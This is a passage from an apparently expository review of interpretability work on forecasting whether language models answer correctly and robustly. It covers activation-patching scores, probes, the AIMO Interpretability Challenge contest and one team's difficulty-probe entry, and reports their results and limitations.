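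Huang and colleagues then changed the prompts without changing the task. The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten changes. The confidence column gives the AUROC for the best of several ways to calculate confidence from the output probabilities.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John | Language | 0.77 | 0.61 | >0.99 |
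| Recalling facts | Examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The patching score was the best predictor for eight of the ten changes. The probe's results show why familiar inputs are a weak test. The probe, which read the last token of the prompt, scored 0.96 on prices in the usual format but 0.63 when the format changed, although the model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%.

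The method requires a mechanism that researchers already know, so it can't be applied to most of what a model does. For the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the format, and on familiar prompts the patching score predicted correctness no better than the model's confidence did. They also found that some subspaces in early layers passed nearly all the swap tests but predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes these early values whether or not it answers correctly.

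### A contest to predict robust answers

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. Entrants' programs make the prediction and may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities. Some alterations reword the problem, rename its variables, move it to another setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant details. Mathematicians also write subtler variants and versions with no solution, which the model should identify as unsolvable.

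GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after the problem was reworded, and a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on another fell from 100% to 10% after the problem was made unsolvable. The organisers planned a final test on 30 unpublished problems, with entrants' programs running offline. Their own first attempts, on one 8-billion-parameter model, reached 58% with a probe and 69% with measures of the model's uncertainty, compared with 50% for guessing. They scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, ahead of a workshop later that month.

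*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry in detail. The team trained probes to predict how long Qwen3.5-4B would reason about a problem, and used the prediction as a measure of difficulty. Its program calls a model's answer robust if the predicted difficulty is low enough. On the organisers' hidden validation cases, the program was right on 10 of 14 for small models and 14 of 21 in the main track. Giving one fixed answer for each model was right on 9 and 12, only one or two fewer. The main track included gpt-oss-120b, which the team could not load on the contest's hardware, so the entry used fixed answers for that model.

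The team's failures are more informative. A rule predicting that easier problems would be more robust had an AUROC of 0.88 on the organisers' published examples. It scored 0.35, worse than chance, on another collection of maths problems, where easier problems were less robust. A different method reached 0.87 in the team's own tests but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. Ishraq and colleagues also traced the organisers' 58% to choosing the best layer after seeing the results. The average over layers was 50%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55%.

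It is less clear what the contest's labels measure. An answer counts as robust if no type of alteration lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and as "spurious" if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. Whenever two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 pairs out of 20). The label therefore seems to depend more on the problem than on how a particular model solves it. The most common cause of a "spurious" label seemed to be an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, though this estimate rests on only seven problems. A model could solve the original by sound reasoning and still fail to detect such a contradiction. The labels therefore can't establish which AI "truly understands the problem", the broader question posed on the contest's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

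Ishraq and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3.5-4B uses the difficulty that their probe reads. They pushed its activations along the probe's direction, trying only one layer and one strength. The probe's readings in later layers shifted as expected, but the model reasoned for just as long as before. A larger push might have worked. Their modest success at forecasting comes from a signal that the model may not use, much like the date in Gemma. Huang and colleagues' forecasts are better evidence of a mechanism because they depend on variables that had already changed the model's answers in swap tests.
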